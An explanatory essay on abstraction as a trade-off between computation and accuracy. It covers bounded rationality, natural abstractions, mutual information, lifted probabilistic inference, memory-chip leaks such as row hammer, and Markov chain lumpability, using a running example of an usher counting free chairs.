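# Abstraction as a way to save computation: reasoning about categories instead of individual things

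## Reasoning about categories instead of individual things

Abstraction is a way of reasoning about many things at once by putting them in a category and tracking a few facts about the group instead of each member. A greengrocer does this when ordering two more crates of apples, and a physicist does it when calculating the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and number of molecules. Abstraction reduces the computation needed, but it makes some answers worse, because two groups can match on the few facts tracked and differ in everything else. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have all studied this trade-off, often as part of the theory of *bounded rationality*, which concerns how someone with limited time, memory and attention thinks and ought to think.

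Suppose a lecture room has 20 numbered chairs, each either free or occupied. An usher could keep a list showing whether each chair is free, or remember only that five of the 20 are. The usher can use either to tell whether there are enough chairs for a party of four, but using the count is faster. If someone asks whether chair 7 is free, the usher needs the list to be sure. An usher who knows only the count can give a 5 in 20 chance, and only if there is no reason to think chair 7 differs from the rest.

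The list is a *detailed model*, which tracks each individual thing separately. "Twenty chairs, five free" is a *coarse model*, which replaces the individuals with a category and a few facts about it. Those facts are the model's *summary*, which here is a count but could also be a total, an average or a typical member. The *level of detail* is how finely a model divides things into groups, and there are levels between the list and the single count. For example, the usher might keep one count per row, or one count for the room plus a separate note on chair 1, the one by the door. *Splitting* means making a coarse model finer by dividing a group or taking one individual out of it.

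A *query* is a question that the reasoner wants to answer using the model. The term comes from Wentworth's *What is Abstraction?* (2019), which starts with a detailed model and a set of queries, keeps the information relevant to those queries, and discards the rest. The reasoner has to choose the queries first because, as Wentworth points out, choosing them afterwards to fit the model's contents can make anything count as a model of anything.

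*Compute cost* is the time, memory or attention needed to build and use a model. When someone moves from chair 3 to chair 9, the usher's list needs two corrections and the count needs none. *Accuracy loss* is how much worse the answers or decisions are than those the detailed model would have given. The comparison is with the detailed model rather than the truth, so an error that arises because the usher's list is an hour out of date doesn't count as accuracy loss.

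Throwing away information usually saves computation, but a small summary can still take a lot of computation to use. A reader of Wentworth's essay asked whether it would still be abstraction if someone threw away the irrelevant information, encrypted the rest, and made the key the solution to a very hard puzzle. Wentworth replied that the essay in effect assumed unlimited computation, and guessed that a probability theory built for reasoners with limited computation would not count the encrypted information as an abstraction.

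### Where the idea comes from

The economist Herbert Simon brought the idea into the theory of choice. Classical economics assumed an "economic man" who knows the options, can calculate what follows from each, and can rank all the results. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, saw no evidence that people perform such calculations when a choice is at all complex. He proposed to study the simplifications that an organism deliberately makes "in order to bring the model within the range of its computing capacity". Such an organism is a *bounded reasoner*, one whose time, memory or attention is limited. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, human vision can follow about four objects at once, and short-term memory holds around seven items, perhaps only four, so a person cannot keep track of twenty chairs individually.

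One of Simon's simplifications is to sort outcomes into categories. Someone selling a house might class offers as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, with the line at $15,000, and treat $16,000 and $25,000 as the same. Any rational seller would prefer $25,000, but Simon pointed out that offers may arrive one at a time, each to be accepted or refused before the next appears, and then the seller needs only the two categories. Simon admitted that this leaves open how to decide where the line goes. Chess players similarly look for clearly won positions instead of grading every position on a fine scale. Simon estimated that a middle-game position has about 10^24 legal continuations over the next sixteen moves, eight by each side, and found that a search for clearly won positions needed to examine fewer than 100. This was a rough trial on two positions, so it is better evidence that such savings are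 possible than that they are typical.

Eleanor Rosch gave the founding statement of this idea in psychology. In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), she argued that the task of a category system is to provide "maximum information with the least cognitive effort". Fine categories let a person predict more about a thing from its label, but they multiply quickly, and it helps to ignore differences that are irrelevant to the purpose at hand. Rosch's second principle was that features in the perceived world come in bundles. For example, wings occur with feathers more often than with fur. If features were combined at random, a person could infer very little from a thing's category beyond the features that defined it.

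Rosch tested where the best compromise lies by asking people to list the features of things at three levels. They listed very few for furniture, many more for chairs, and not significantly more for kitchen chairs than for chairs. Psychologists therefore call "chair" a *basic-level* category. The basic level can change with the situation and the person's expertise. Rosch remarked that someone buying from dozens of chairs in a furniture store will think about them more finely than "chair", and Lupyan (2026) reports in *Categorization* that bird experts identify a species as easily as they identify something as a bird. Rosch's account explains the categories that a culture's language contains, and Rosch warned against reading it as a theory of how individual speakers process them. Whether individual people drop detail to save effort has to be tested separately.

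Later work on this idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, who write for the online forum LessWrong. In *Reductionism*, Yudkowsky (2008) considers a computer model of the airflow around a Boeing 747 that does not represent quarks. A model built up from quarks would predict the flight more accurately, but it would take far too long to run, and all the computers in the world in 2008 could not have stored it. Yudkowsky also describes a man who said he had been a naval gunner and insisted that relativity gives the wrong trajectory for an artillery shell. Yudkowsky replied that relativity always gives the more accurate trajectory, but the answer might come too late to be useful. On this view, people describe the aeroplane at different levels, but the aeroplane itself has only the lowest one.

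Wentworth is interested in models that contain several levels together, such as a table, its pieces and their atoms, and in how to move between those levels consistently. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, Wentworth (2019) argues that abstraction is needed because a map is smaller than the territory it describes, so it has to leave something out unless the territory has a symmetry that allows perfect compression. Wentworth also distinguishes exact abstraction from the more common inexact kind. Replacing "1+1=2×1" and "2+2=2×2" with "n+n=2×n" is exact because it loses nothing that the theorem needs. Treating 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts on a chip as the same logical zero is inexact because, although it nearly always works, electrical noise occasionally produces a wrong output.

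### Four things it is easily confused with

Someone can also say "five chairs are free" because they don't know which ones are. An usher who has the list chooses to work from the count and can still look up chair 7, but a caller who hears the count over the telephone has no list to check. Not knowing the details doesn't reduce the computation either. There are 15,504 ways for five of twenty chairs to be free, and if the caller insists on a detailed model, they have to spread probability over all of them.

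Leaving a thing out altogether is different from summarising it as part of a group. The line is thin, since all categorising sets some features aside, as Lupyan notes, and an omitted thing could be described as a group with an empty summary. But the difference matters in practice when people need chairs. An usher with a count of the free chairs can tell whether four people can sit down, which nobody can tell from a floor plan that shows only walls and doors.

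Rough calculation on a full model is the hardest of the four to distinguish from abstraction. Simon's 1955 paper equates simplifying assumptions with approximating procedures, but his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), separates two routes. A decision maker can find the best solution for a simplified world or a good enough solution for a more realistic one, and neither route is better in general. In the lecture room, the realistic route might be to keep the whole list but read only the first four entries, find one free chair, and multiply by five. The estimate may well be off, but reading more of the list will correct it, whereas no further work on "five free" will show whether chair 7 is one of the five.

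Simon's example of the simplified world was a company that has to plan production while future sales are uncertain. The full problem can require too much computation to solve. If every cost is a quadratic function, however, the best decision rule is linear, and the planners need only the expected level of sales, not the spread or shape of the forecast. Real costs are only approximately quadratic, so the rule that is optimal for the simplified company is at best satisfactory for a real one.

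Yudkowsky (2008), in *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace*, invents the word "wiggin" for a person with green eyes and black hair. The word is useful if green-eyed people have black hair more often than average, or if wiggins share some further trait, such as a taste for ketchup. Otherwise, nobody can infer anything from it beyond the two features that define it. Similarly, the usher could infer nothing new from calling the twenty chairs "the Monday chairs", but can work something out from "five free". Categories can also be useful without names. In one of Lupyan's examples, an animal that recognises a new substance as edible has put it in a category.

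### Measuring information and choice

How much one fact reveals about another is something that information theory can measure. Its unit is the *bit*, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The *entropy* of a system is, roughly, the average number of such questions it takes to find out the system's state, using the best possible questions. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Entropy, and Short Codes*, gives two small cases. A system with eight equally likely states has an entropy of 3 bits. A system with four states of probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 has an entropy of 1.75 bits, because half the time the first question ("is it the most likely state?") finishes the job. The general formula is

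H(S) = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s),

where the sum runs over all the states s. If each chair in the lecture room is free or occupied with equal probability, independently of the others, the full list has an entropy of 20 bits.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits that one variable tells about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

Suppose X has eight equally likely states and Y has four, and the two are always both odd or both even. Finding each state separately would take 3 + 2 = 5 yes-or-no questions. Finding them together takes only 4, because learning X rules out half the states of Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The mutual information would be zero for a wiggin with no extra traits and no link between eye colour and hair colour. The mutual information between the list of chairs and the number free is a little over 3 of the list's 20 bits.

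Bits measure the amount of information, and decision theorists use *expected utility* to assess whether that information matters to anyone. In Simon's notation, an action a can lead to outcomes s, each with a payoff V(s) and a probability P_a(s) that depends on the action. The rule is to choose the action with the largest Σ V(s)P_a(s), the average payoff weighted by probability.

Suppose a visitor on crutches can use only chair 1, by the door. Sitting there is worth 10, a seat in an overflow room is worth 4, and going in to find chair 1 occupied is worth 0. An usher who has only the count of free chairs gives chair 1 a 1/4 probability of being free. Sending the visitor in then has an expected value of 2.5, so the usher chooses the overflow room, which is worth 4. An usher who has the list of free chairs sends the visitor in when chair 1 is free and to the overflow room otherwise, which averages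 1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × 4 = 5.5. The accuracy loss of the coarse model for this decision is therefore 5.5 − 4 = 1.5.

Most practical reasoning involves more than one choice. A *planning problem* consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, how each action changes the state, and the payoffs along the way. A plan specifies what to do and when, and a good plan has a high expected total payoff. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher John Pollock, who supposed that a person makes 300 decisions in a week, each with just two options. That gives 2^300 possible plans, or about 10^90, which is more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. The number of states grows in the same way. An usher planning a whole evening seat by seat would have to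 provide for 1,048,576 possible arrangements of the room, compared with 21 possible values of the count.

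## Which questions a summary can still answer

An usher who keeps only a count of the free chairs, instead of a list of which ones are free, loses most of the information, but how much that matters depends on what people ask. If each of 20 chairs is independently free with probability 1/2, the list contains 20 bits of information and the count keeps about 3.2 of them. The other 16.8 bits, an average over all possible counts, concern which chairs are free. When the count is five, there are 15,504 equally likely arrangements, and identifying the right one would take another 13.9 bits.

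Suppose five chairs are free and someone asks whether there are at least three. The usher can say yes with certainty, exactly as if the list were to hand. About chair 1, by the door, the usher can still say only that the probability is 1/4. Then a couple ask whether two neighbouring chairs are free. If all 20 chairs stand in one row, the 15 occupied ones have 16 gaps between and around them. For no two free chairs to touch, each gap must contain at most one, and there are C(16,5) = 4,368 ways to arrange that. The probability that the couple can sit together is therefore

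1 − C(16,5)/C(20,5) = 1 − 4,368/15,504 ≈ 0.72.

The usher lacks 13.9 bits of information about the room as a whole. But by the entropy formula, the usher lacks only 0.81 bits about chair 1, 0.86 bits about the couple's question, and none about whether three chairs are free.

The same summary can also settle a question on one evening but not on another. In a row of 20 chairs, at most ten can be free without two of them being adjacent, so if the count is eleven or more, the couple can certainly sit together. If the count is five, the usher is less sure of this than someone who knew nothing about the room, who would put the chance at 98%. These probabilities assume that every arrangement is equally likely, which is wrong if people prefer the back of the room.

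### Keeping what the queries need

Wentworth's definition of abstraction, which keeps what a chosen set of queries needs and discards the rest, builds on this dependence. In *What is Abstraction?*, each query is an event that can have a probability. The reasoner works out those probabilities from the detailed model and keeps nothing else. The resulting coarse model satisfies

P(q | coarse model) = P(q | detailed model) for every query q in the set.

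In the lecture room, the queries might be "is at least one chair free?", "are at least two free?" and so on up to twenty. The answers are yes up to the number of free chairs and no after that, so the count alone determines all twenty. If the usher also asks "is chair 1 free?", the smallest adequate model is the count plus the status of chair 1. If the usher asks that about every chair, the smallest adequate model is the full list. If the only question is whether at least three chairs are free, one bit is enough.

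Summaries in real use usually contain extra information. Wentworth notes that a paper street map shows the streets but also contains information about the position of every atom in the paper. In *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, Millidge (2021) similarly defines an abstraction as a small set of summaries that someone can use to answer a set of queries about a system.

Wentworth's warning against choosing the queries afterwards to fit the model applies to some of the essay's own examples, since nobody lists queries before drawing a map of New York or telling a friend "I'm going to play tennis". An usher who remembers only whether the number of free chairs is odd or even can always answer "is the number odd?" but almost no other question. Millidge's requirement that the summaries be few doesn't rule out the usher's model, since it stores only one bit.

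One commenter on the essay made the point with DNA. MD5 is a standard procedure that turns any text into a number that looks random. The commenter proposed the word "ana" for DNA sequences whose MD5 number is prime. Hardly anyone has a use for this category, but that would change if someone wired an ana detector to the trigger of something important. A detective who knew only that the culprit's DNA was ana would have a use for it too, until the full genome came back from the laboratory. Wentworth agreed that this was technically true but thought it mattered less than it seems. Writing DNA as a string of four letters helps with a very wide range of goals, and the MD5 number helps with very few. Wentworth's term for a case where many queries need roughly the same information is a *natural abstraction*. (Whether different minds would all arrive at the same ones is a further claim.)

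To find out which queries a model gets right under this definition, the reasoner has to compare the coarse model's answers with the detailed model's, one query at a time. This uses up the computation they hoped to save.

### Information that travels

Wentworth's repair is to let distance pick out the queries. Wentworth (2020), in *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, describes a good summary of a thing as one that keeps all the information relevant "far away". Write X for the detailed state of the thing, f(X) for its summary, and Y for anything far from it. Between X and Y lie some nearby things, Z, through which X affects Y. If Z is noisy, it wipes out most of the fine detail, and the summary has to keep only what gets through:

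P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

The equation covers questions about Y. It promises nothing about Z, or about the details of X itself.

Suppose everyone in the lecture room goes out for coffee after the talk, and the kitchen staff want to know how many cups they will need. The number of occupied chairs is as useful to them as the full seating plan, because people mix in the corridor on the way. During the talk, however, the seating plan matters to someone sitting next to a man with a bad cough.

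Wentworth gives the example of an astronomer who treats distant stars as points, each with a mass, a momentum and a position, and ignores the motion of the plasma inside them. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a critical review of Wentworth's work, describes a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but can ignore the movements of individual hairs, because their effects are lost in noise before they make any difference the mouse could predict.

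The children's game of telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line, shows why noise is so effective. If the message is a yes or no, each equally likely, and each player mishears it one time in ten, the first listener has 0.53 bits of information about the original message and the tenth has about 0.008. Chan and colleagues formally prove a general result of Wentworth's, the *telephone theorem*. The mutual information between the first message and the nth can't rise as n grows, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off. From then on, each player passes along practically all the information that is left. That information must be carried by some quantity that stays practically the same from one message to the next. In a sealed, insulated box of gas, for example, the energy and the number of molecules stay the same, while the positions of individual molecules soon become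 unpredictable.

Distance here means the number of noisy steps information passes through, which physical distance predicts poorly. Starlight crosses many light-years with its information nearly intact, and a photograph can preserve a face for a century, but a brick wall hides what is six inches behind it.

The theorem supports the summaries people use less than it might seem to, because it describes the limit of infinitely many steps. Chan and colleagues point out that a gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. A summary that kept only the information that survives infinitely many steps would omit the speed. Most useful summaries are for distances in between, where the theorem can't be used to tell which details have already been lost.

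### Several groups at once

A reasoner usually summarises many things together, such as all the stars in a region or all the lecture rooms on a campus. The condition is then that the details of far-apart things are independent once the summaries are known. Wentworth explains that this lets an astronomer with detailed data on one star work out its mass and position, use the coarse model to predict the mass and position of a second star, and then infer what those imply about the second star's details. The result should match what the astronomer would have got by reasoning directly from one star's details to the other's. This works for questions about how stars move, as long as they stay far apart. It fails when two stars come close enough to tear each other apart with their gravity, because then the shape of each one matters.

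In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) add a second condition. The parts must still be independent given the summary, but it must also be possible to recover the summary from any one part. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Once the temperature is known, the details of well-separated chunks are independent, and a thermometer in any chunk gives the same reading. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a summary meeting both conditions is the smallest that makes the parts independent, because any other summary that does so must contain all of its information. The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately, which matters because exact cases are rare.

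The usher's count fails both tests if the parts are the individual chairs. Looking at chair 1 reveals, on average, only about 0.04 bits about the count. Knowing the count also makes the chairs dependent when they weren't before. With five of the 20 chairs free, the chance that chair 2 is free is 5/20, but it drops to 4/19 once the usher learns that chair 1 is free. The count is useful because of what people want from the room, such as seats for a party of four or cups of coffee afterwards, but it isn't a natural summary in this sense. The probability that any given seat fills up, which depends on how popular the speaker is, comes closer to being one. Given that probability, the seats are independent, and in a hall with thousands of seats it can be estimated well from either half.

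Both conditions also depend on how the reasoner divides the world into parts. Chan and colleagues imagine two particles that are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right. Someone who describes the system by the two positions can tell from either particle which side both are on. Someone who describes it by the centre of mass and the distance between the particles finds no such shared information. Physicists use both descriptions, and Chan and colleagues see no general rule for choosing between them. With the repair, the reasoner no longer has to pick the queries by hand, but still has to pick the variables, and that choice can change the summary.

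### Predicting what an action will do

A summary that predicts well can still mislead someone who is deciding what to do. Suppose the usher uses the number of occupied chairs to predict, reliably, how many cups the kitchen will use. One evening the kitchen is short of cups, so the usher asks ten people to stand at the back. The forecast drops by ten, but the people standing still drink coffee. The count was a good predictor only because almost everyone who came sat down.

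Wentworth therefore wants the set of queries to include questions about interventions. The usual notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who writes do(X = x) for reaching in and setting X to x, as opposed to observing that X equals x. A summary supports action if

P(Y | do(f(X) = n)) = P(Y | do(X = x)) for every detailed state x with f(x) = n.

Every way of bringing the summary to the value n must have the same effect on distant things. Wentworth's example is a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Someone planning the Los Angeles end needs to know which highway they will arrive on and roughly when. They can choose the route through San Francisco later, because any route that gets them to the highway by noon has the same effect on the rest of the trip.

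This condition is often too strict. The usual gas laws rely on the molecules being spread out in the normal way, and would fail if someone pushed all the molecules in one region into a corner of it. Wentworth suggests a weaker version, in which the intervention picks a detailed state at random from those that fit the summary. An engineer can then still predict what happens when a piston compresses a gas, but has no guarantee about interventions that aim for an unusual arrangement of molecules. Someone with a reason to look for such an arrangement may find one.

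### Leaks

Programmers say that an abstraction *leaks* when detail that the summary discards turns out to affect distant things. Chan and colleagues think almost all abstractions leak to some extent, though many work very well despite being far smaller than what they describe.

A shared cause can also produce a leak, even when nothing travels from one place to another. Suppose the same contractor fitted out two lecture rooms and put a wobbly chair in position 7 in both. An usher who knows both counts and sees that chair 7 is empty in one room has reason to think it is empty in the other, so the details of the two rooms are not independent given the counts. Wentworth distinguishes this from coincidence. Two distant stars that happen to flare at the same time involve no leak, but if flares on one star regularly helped to predict flares on the other, even after accounting for their masses and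 positions, the astronomer's summary would be missing something.

A leak may also be harmless. Wentworth's main example is two running copies of the same program, each summarised by its goal. The summaries leave out the code, which is identical in both, so the details of the copies are correlated and the abstraction leaks. But the outcome depends only on what the programs do with their inputs, and Wentworth conceded that it wasn't clear why this leak should matter. The ushers' leak doesn't matter either if they only want the total number of free chairs in the two rooms.

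A reader of Wentworth's early posts raised a harder case, a fault in memory chips called *row hammer*. To a programmer, a computer's main memory is a set of numbered addresses, each holding a value that stays the same until a program writes a new one. Physically, each bit is a small electric charge, and the charges sit in long rows. They drain away over time, so the computer restores every row at least once every 64 milliseconds. To read a row, the computer raises the voltage on a wire that runs along it. If this happens often enough, charges in nearby rows drain faster, and some bits are lost before their row is next restored.

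*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) showed that an ordinary program could cause this. The program alternated between reading two addresses, chosen so that the chip had to close one row and open another each time. On one Intel machine this flipped more than 11,000 bits, whether the memory started as all zeros or all ones, although the program never wrote anything. A control program that read a single address repeatedly flipped none, because the row stayed open. Separate tests of 129 memory modules found errors in 110, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. As few as 139,000 accesses were enough, which take about seven milliseconds at the fastest rate the chips allow.

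Row hammer is a difficult case for Wentworth's repair because the damaged rows can count as both near to and far from the row that the program reads. They are physically close to it, so the summary arguably doesn't cover them. But they may hold another program's data, which to a programmer is as distant as anything in the machine. Noise doesn't wipe out the error afterwards, because the computer copies a flipped bit as accurately as any other. Kim and colleagues believed that an attacker could use the effect to crash a system or perhaps take control of it.

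The programmer's model still predicts memory correctly almost all the time, because ordinary programs rarely open the same rows so many times between refreshes. It fails when someone chooses an action to exploit the missing detail. The weaker condition on interventions leaves out such cases, so good performance in normal use is poor evidence that a summary will remain accurate against an adversary.

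Engineers can respond by adding detail to the model or by stopping the leak. Some newer chips count how often each row has opened and refresh its neighbours when the count gets high. Kim and colleagues proposed refreshing the neighbours with a small probability every time a row opens, which has less overhead because nothing has to be counted. A row that opens many thousands of times will almost certainly have its neighbours refreshed along the way.

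Both methods require the engineer to know which rows are neighbours. Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues (2025), in *ColumnDisturb*, found a related fault that spreads along the columns of a chip instead of between adjacent rows. Opening one row could disturb cells in up to 3,072 others, some far away on the chip. The fault appeared in chips from all three major manufacturers and took less time to appear in newer generations. Only one module showed errors within the normal refresh period, so for now the fault is mostly a concern for future chips. Yüksel and colleagues estimate that refreshing all the memory often enough to prevent it would cut the system's throughput by 42% and raise its energy use by 67.5%. Refreshing only the vulnerable rows would avoid about 70% of that slowdown, but the engineer would first have to identify them, and a list of addresses and values doesn't show which rows are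 vulnerable.

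## How grouping interchangeable things saves computation

An usher who can see the room saves little work by keeping a count of free chairs instead of a full list, because the list has only 20 entries. The savings are large when the usher doesn't know which chairs will be free and has to reason about the possibilities, for example to work out the chance that a party of four will find seats at eight o'clock. A model that tracks each chair then has to cover 1,048,576 arrangements, while one that tracks only the count has to cover 21 possible counts. Each extra chair doubles the number of arrangements but adds only one possible count.

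For questions about the number of free chairs, the coarse model loses no accuracy if the chairs are *interchangeable*, meaning that swapping any two changes no probability or payoff in the model. All arrangements with five free chairs are then equally likely and equally good, so the usher can calculate for one arrangement and multiply by 15,504.

### Counting the states

If 12 of the chairs have cushions and 8 are plain, and visitors care about the difference, the usher needs two counts. The number of free cushioned chairs can be anything from 0 to 12 and the number of free plain ones anything from 0 to 8, which makes 13 × 9 = 117 states. If only chair 1 needs separate treatment, it has two states and the other 19 chairs have 20 possible counts, which makes 40. In general, if the usher divides two-state things into groups of sizes n₁, n₂, …, n_g, the number of states is

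(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ⋯ (n_g + 1).

If each of n interchangeable things has r possible states instead of two, the number of combinations of counts is C(n + r − 1, r − 1) instead of n + 1. *Lifted Probabilistic Inference with Counting Formulas* (Milch, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2008) uses this formula for the same purpose. If a chair can be free, occupied or broken, 20 chairs have about 3.5 billion arrangements but only 231 combinations of counts.

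Every split makes the product larger, and enough splits bring back the full cost:

| How the usher divides the 20 chairs | Number of states |
|---|---|
| One group of 20 | 21 |
| Chair 1 and a group of 19 | 40 |
| Groups of 12 and 8 | 117 |
| Five groups of 4 | 3,125 |
| Ten pairs | 59,049 |
| Twenty single chairs | 1,048,576 |

Taking individual chairs out of the group one at a time gives the model 40 states, then 76, then 144, so each of the first few exceptions nearly doubles its size. After ten exceptions, it has 11,264 states.

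### One calculation for many individuals

*Lifted probabilistic inference* is a family of methods for calculating probabilities about a group without going through its members one by one. The word "lifted" comes from automated logic, where a program can reason once about "every X" instead of repeating the same steps for each individual. David Poole's *First-order probabilistic inference* (2003) brought the idea to probability, starting from the principle that individuals have the same probability when a reasoner has the same information about them.

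In Poole's example, a witness sees a very tall person with purple hair and a purple car commit a crime. Joe, who lives in the town, has purple hair, a purple car and size 12 shoes. The probability that Joe is guilty depends on how many other people might fit the description, so the reasoner can't leave out the rest of the town. A detailed model has six variables for each person (sex, height, shoe size, hair colour, car colour and guilt) and one for how conservative the town is, which makes 60,001 variables for 10,000 people.

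Poole's method takes Joe out and treats the other 9,999 people as a group. Their hair colours aren't independent, because purple hair is rarer in a conservative town, but they become independent once the reasoner assumes a particular kind of town. For each kind, the method works out the probability p that one representative person is guilty and fits the description. The probability that at least one of m such people does is then

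1 − (1 − p)^m.

The method combines this with what the reasoner knows about Joe and weights the two kinds of town by their probabilities. A bigger town adds almost no work, because m is only an exponent, but it can change the answer a great deal. For example, if we consider only hair colour, one person in 1,000 in Poole's conservative town has purple hair, so the chance that somebody besides Joe has it is about 9% in a village of 100 people and over 99.99% in a town of 10,000.

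This shortcut relies on people being independent once the kind of town is known. Counting also works when the members of a group affect one another directly. Imagine a room of three chairs and visitors who like company, so that every pair of occupied chairs doubles the weight of an arrangement. (A weight is a number proportional to a probability.) The empty room has weight 1, and so does each of the three arrangements with one person. Each of the three arrangements with two people has weight 2. The full room contains three pairs, so it has weight 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The total is

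1×1 + 3×1 + 3×2 + 1×8 = 18,

and the room is full with probability 8/18, or 44%. The calculation has four terms, one for each count, where a full list would have eight. For 20 chairs it would have 21 terms. It can even answer a query about a single chair, as long as nothing distinguishes that chair from the others, because the chance that chair 1 is free equals the average share of chairs that are free. With three chairs that is 5/18.

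Niepert and Van den Broeck (2014) use examples like this in *Tractability through Exchangeability* to explain why lifted methods can handle millions of variables that all depend on each other. Most methods for calculating probabilities save work by finding independent variables, but there are none in the room of sociable visitors. They describe the exact lifted methods as taking essentially the same three steps: find a summary that determines the probability of an arrangement, go through its possible values, and count the arrangements with each value.

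Their argument also shows that the comparison between 1,048,576 and 21 is misleading if the chairs are independent. A detailed model then needs only 20 probabilities, one per chair, and the usher can find the distribution of the total by adding one chair at a time. This takes little computation even if all 20 probabilities differ. Grouping saves the most computation when things are alike and also depend on one another.

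### Keeping the count while doing other work

Milch and colleagues consider a workshop whose organisers have invited 50 people and want to know whether more than 35 will come. A table that gives the answer for every possible set of attendees needs 2^51 entries, over two quadrillion. A table that uses only the number of attendees needs 2 × 51 = 102 entries.

In one of Milch and colleagues' tests, the attendance of 50 people at a workshop depended on several yes-or-no features, such as its location and date, and the organisers wanted the probability that the workshop would lead to a series of meetings. An earlier lifted method already treated the people as a group, but it removed them from the calculation before the features. Because every feature affected the same attendance figures, this left a single table covering all the features jointly, with 2^m entries for m features. Their program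 kept the number of attendees as a variable. For each of its 51 possible values, the program could process the features one at a time and multiply the results. Its running time grew in proportion to the number of features, while the earlier method's grew exponentially.

The order of the calculation mattered as much as grouping the people. Finding the best order is a hard computational problem, so the program uses a rule of thumb, choosing at each stage the step that creates the smallest tables.

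### Where the savings run out

The computation a lifted method needs can grow polynomially with the number of things, but it grows much faster with the number of facts about each one. Niepert and Van den Broeck give the example of people who may or may not smoke and may or may not have cancer. If smoking makes cancer more likely, separate counts of smokers and cancer patients are not enough, so the model has to count four kinds of people. With w yes-or-no facts there are 2^w kinds. For 20 people, one fact gives 21 possible combinations of counts, two give 1,771, three give 888,030, and four give about 3.2 billion. A model that tracked each person separately would have far more, with 2^80 arrangements for four facts, but 3.2 billion combinations are still a lot to compute.

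Facts about pairs can stop people from being interchangeable. If the usher learns that Anna is a friend of Ben, Ben of Carla and so on through the room, soon no two people have the same place in the network, and swapping them changes the probabilities. Niepert and Van den Broeck explain that unlimited evidence of this kind makes computing the probabilities *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. With evidence about a fixed number of pairs, the computing time remains polynomial in the number of people.

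General rules about pairs are easier to handle than facts about particular pairs, because a rule applies to everyone in the same way. *A Fast Model Counting Algorithm for Two-Variable Logic* (Sun, Klipfel and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for counting the situations that fit a rule such as "a person adopts a habit exactly when at least k of their friends have adopted it". The method takes time polynomial in the number of people. Polynomial time can still be slow, but the exponent now grows in proportion to k, whereas in the best earlier method it grew with the square of k. For rules that relate three individuals at once, researchers have found cases that probably can't be counted in polynomial time.

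Ge, Juba and Nilsson (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes*, avoid this barrier by looking for provable bounds on a probability instead of its exact value. They keep a short list of named individuals and treat everyone else as interchangeable. The method works even if the number of other people is unknown or infinite.

### When evidence tells members apart

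If the usher learns that chair 7 is occupied, that chair is no longer interchangeable with the rest, and a lifted method has to split it off. This adds no computation here, because the state of chair 7 is now known and the other 19 chairs have only 20 possible counts. Uncertain evidence takes more computation. Suppose a colleague reports five chairs as free and 15 as occupied, with the same chance of error for each chair. The usher now needs one count for each group, and the number of states rises from 21 to 6 × 16 = 96. If 20 visitors each report on a different chair and some are more reliable than others, the usher may be unable to treat any two chairs alike.

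Both Poole and Milch and colleagues accept that in the worst case their methods end up treating every individual separately. Poole thought that many cases would go much better than that, but left open how much the method would save in practice. (Whether a reasoner should make a split that isn't strictly necessary is a separate question.)

Language models may reuse computation in a similar way. Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, propose that inputs a model treats as the same case activate a shared internal component, so training on some of them changes the model's answers to all of them. They taught models a rule based on remainders after division, leaving out one kind of example, and the models often extended the rule to that kind. Next they gave the models examples in which that kind was an exception, while repeating the earlier lessons. The models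 often began to get other cases wrong too. One would expect this if the models still grouped the exception with the other cases, but the evidence is only about behaviour. Park and Choi haven't identified the shared components, and training on one thing could disturb another for other reasons.

### When the count predicts the next count

To plan a whole evening, the usher also has to predict how the room will change. A *Markov chain* is a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and not on how the process got there. In the early 1960s, the mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell worked out when a Markov chain is still a Markov chain after someone merges its states into groups. Their word for this property is *lumpability*. Banisch and Lima (2012), in *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks*, state the condition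 as follows. For any two groups A and B,

P(next state is in B | present state is x)

must be the same for every state x in A.

In the lecture room, each group consists of all the arrangements with a given number of free chairs. Suppose nobody leaves, and every free chair has a 10% chance of filling in the next minute, independently of the others. If five chairs are free, the chance that all five are still free a minute later is 0.9^5, or about 59%. This is true whichever five they are, so the number of free chairs now is enough to predict the number a minute later.

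Now suppose the eight chairs near the door fill faster, with a 20% chance per minute, and the other twelve have a 5% chance. If the five free chairs are all near the door, the chance that none of them fills in the next minute is 0.8^5, or 33%. If they are all further in, it is 0.95^5, or 77%. The count is five in both cases, so the condition fails. The usher can now do better by remembering the past. If the doors opened long ago, most of the chairs near them have probably filled, and the five that remain are likely to be the slow ones. The usher can avoid the need to remember by keeping one count for the chairs near the door and another for the rest, which takes 9 × 13 = 117 states instead of 21.

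Interchangeability guarantees that a Markov chain is lumpable, but a chain can also be lumpable without it. For example, if exactly one person comes in every minute and sits down, the number of free chairs falls by one each minute, even if people prefer the chairs near the door.

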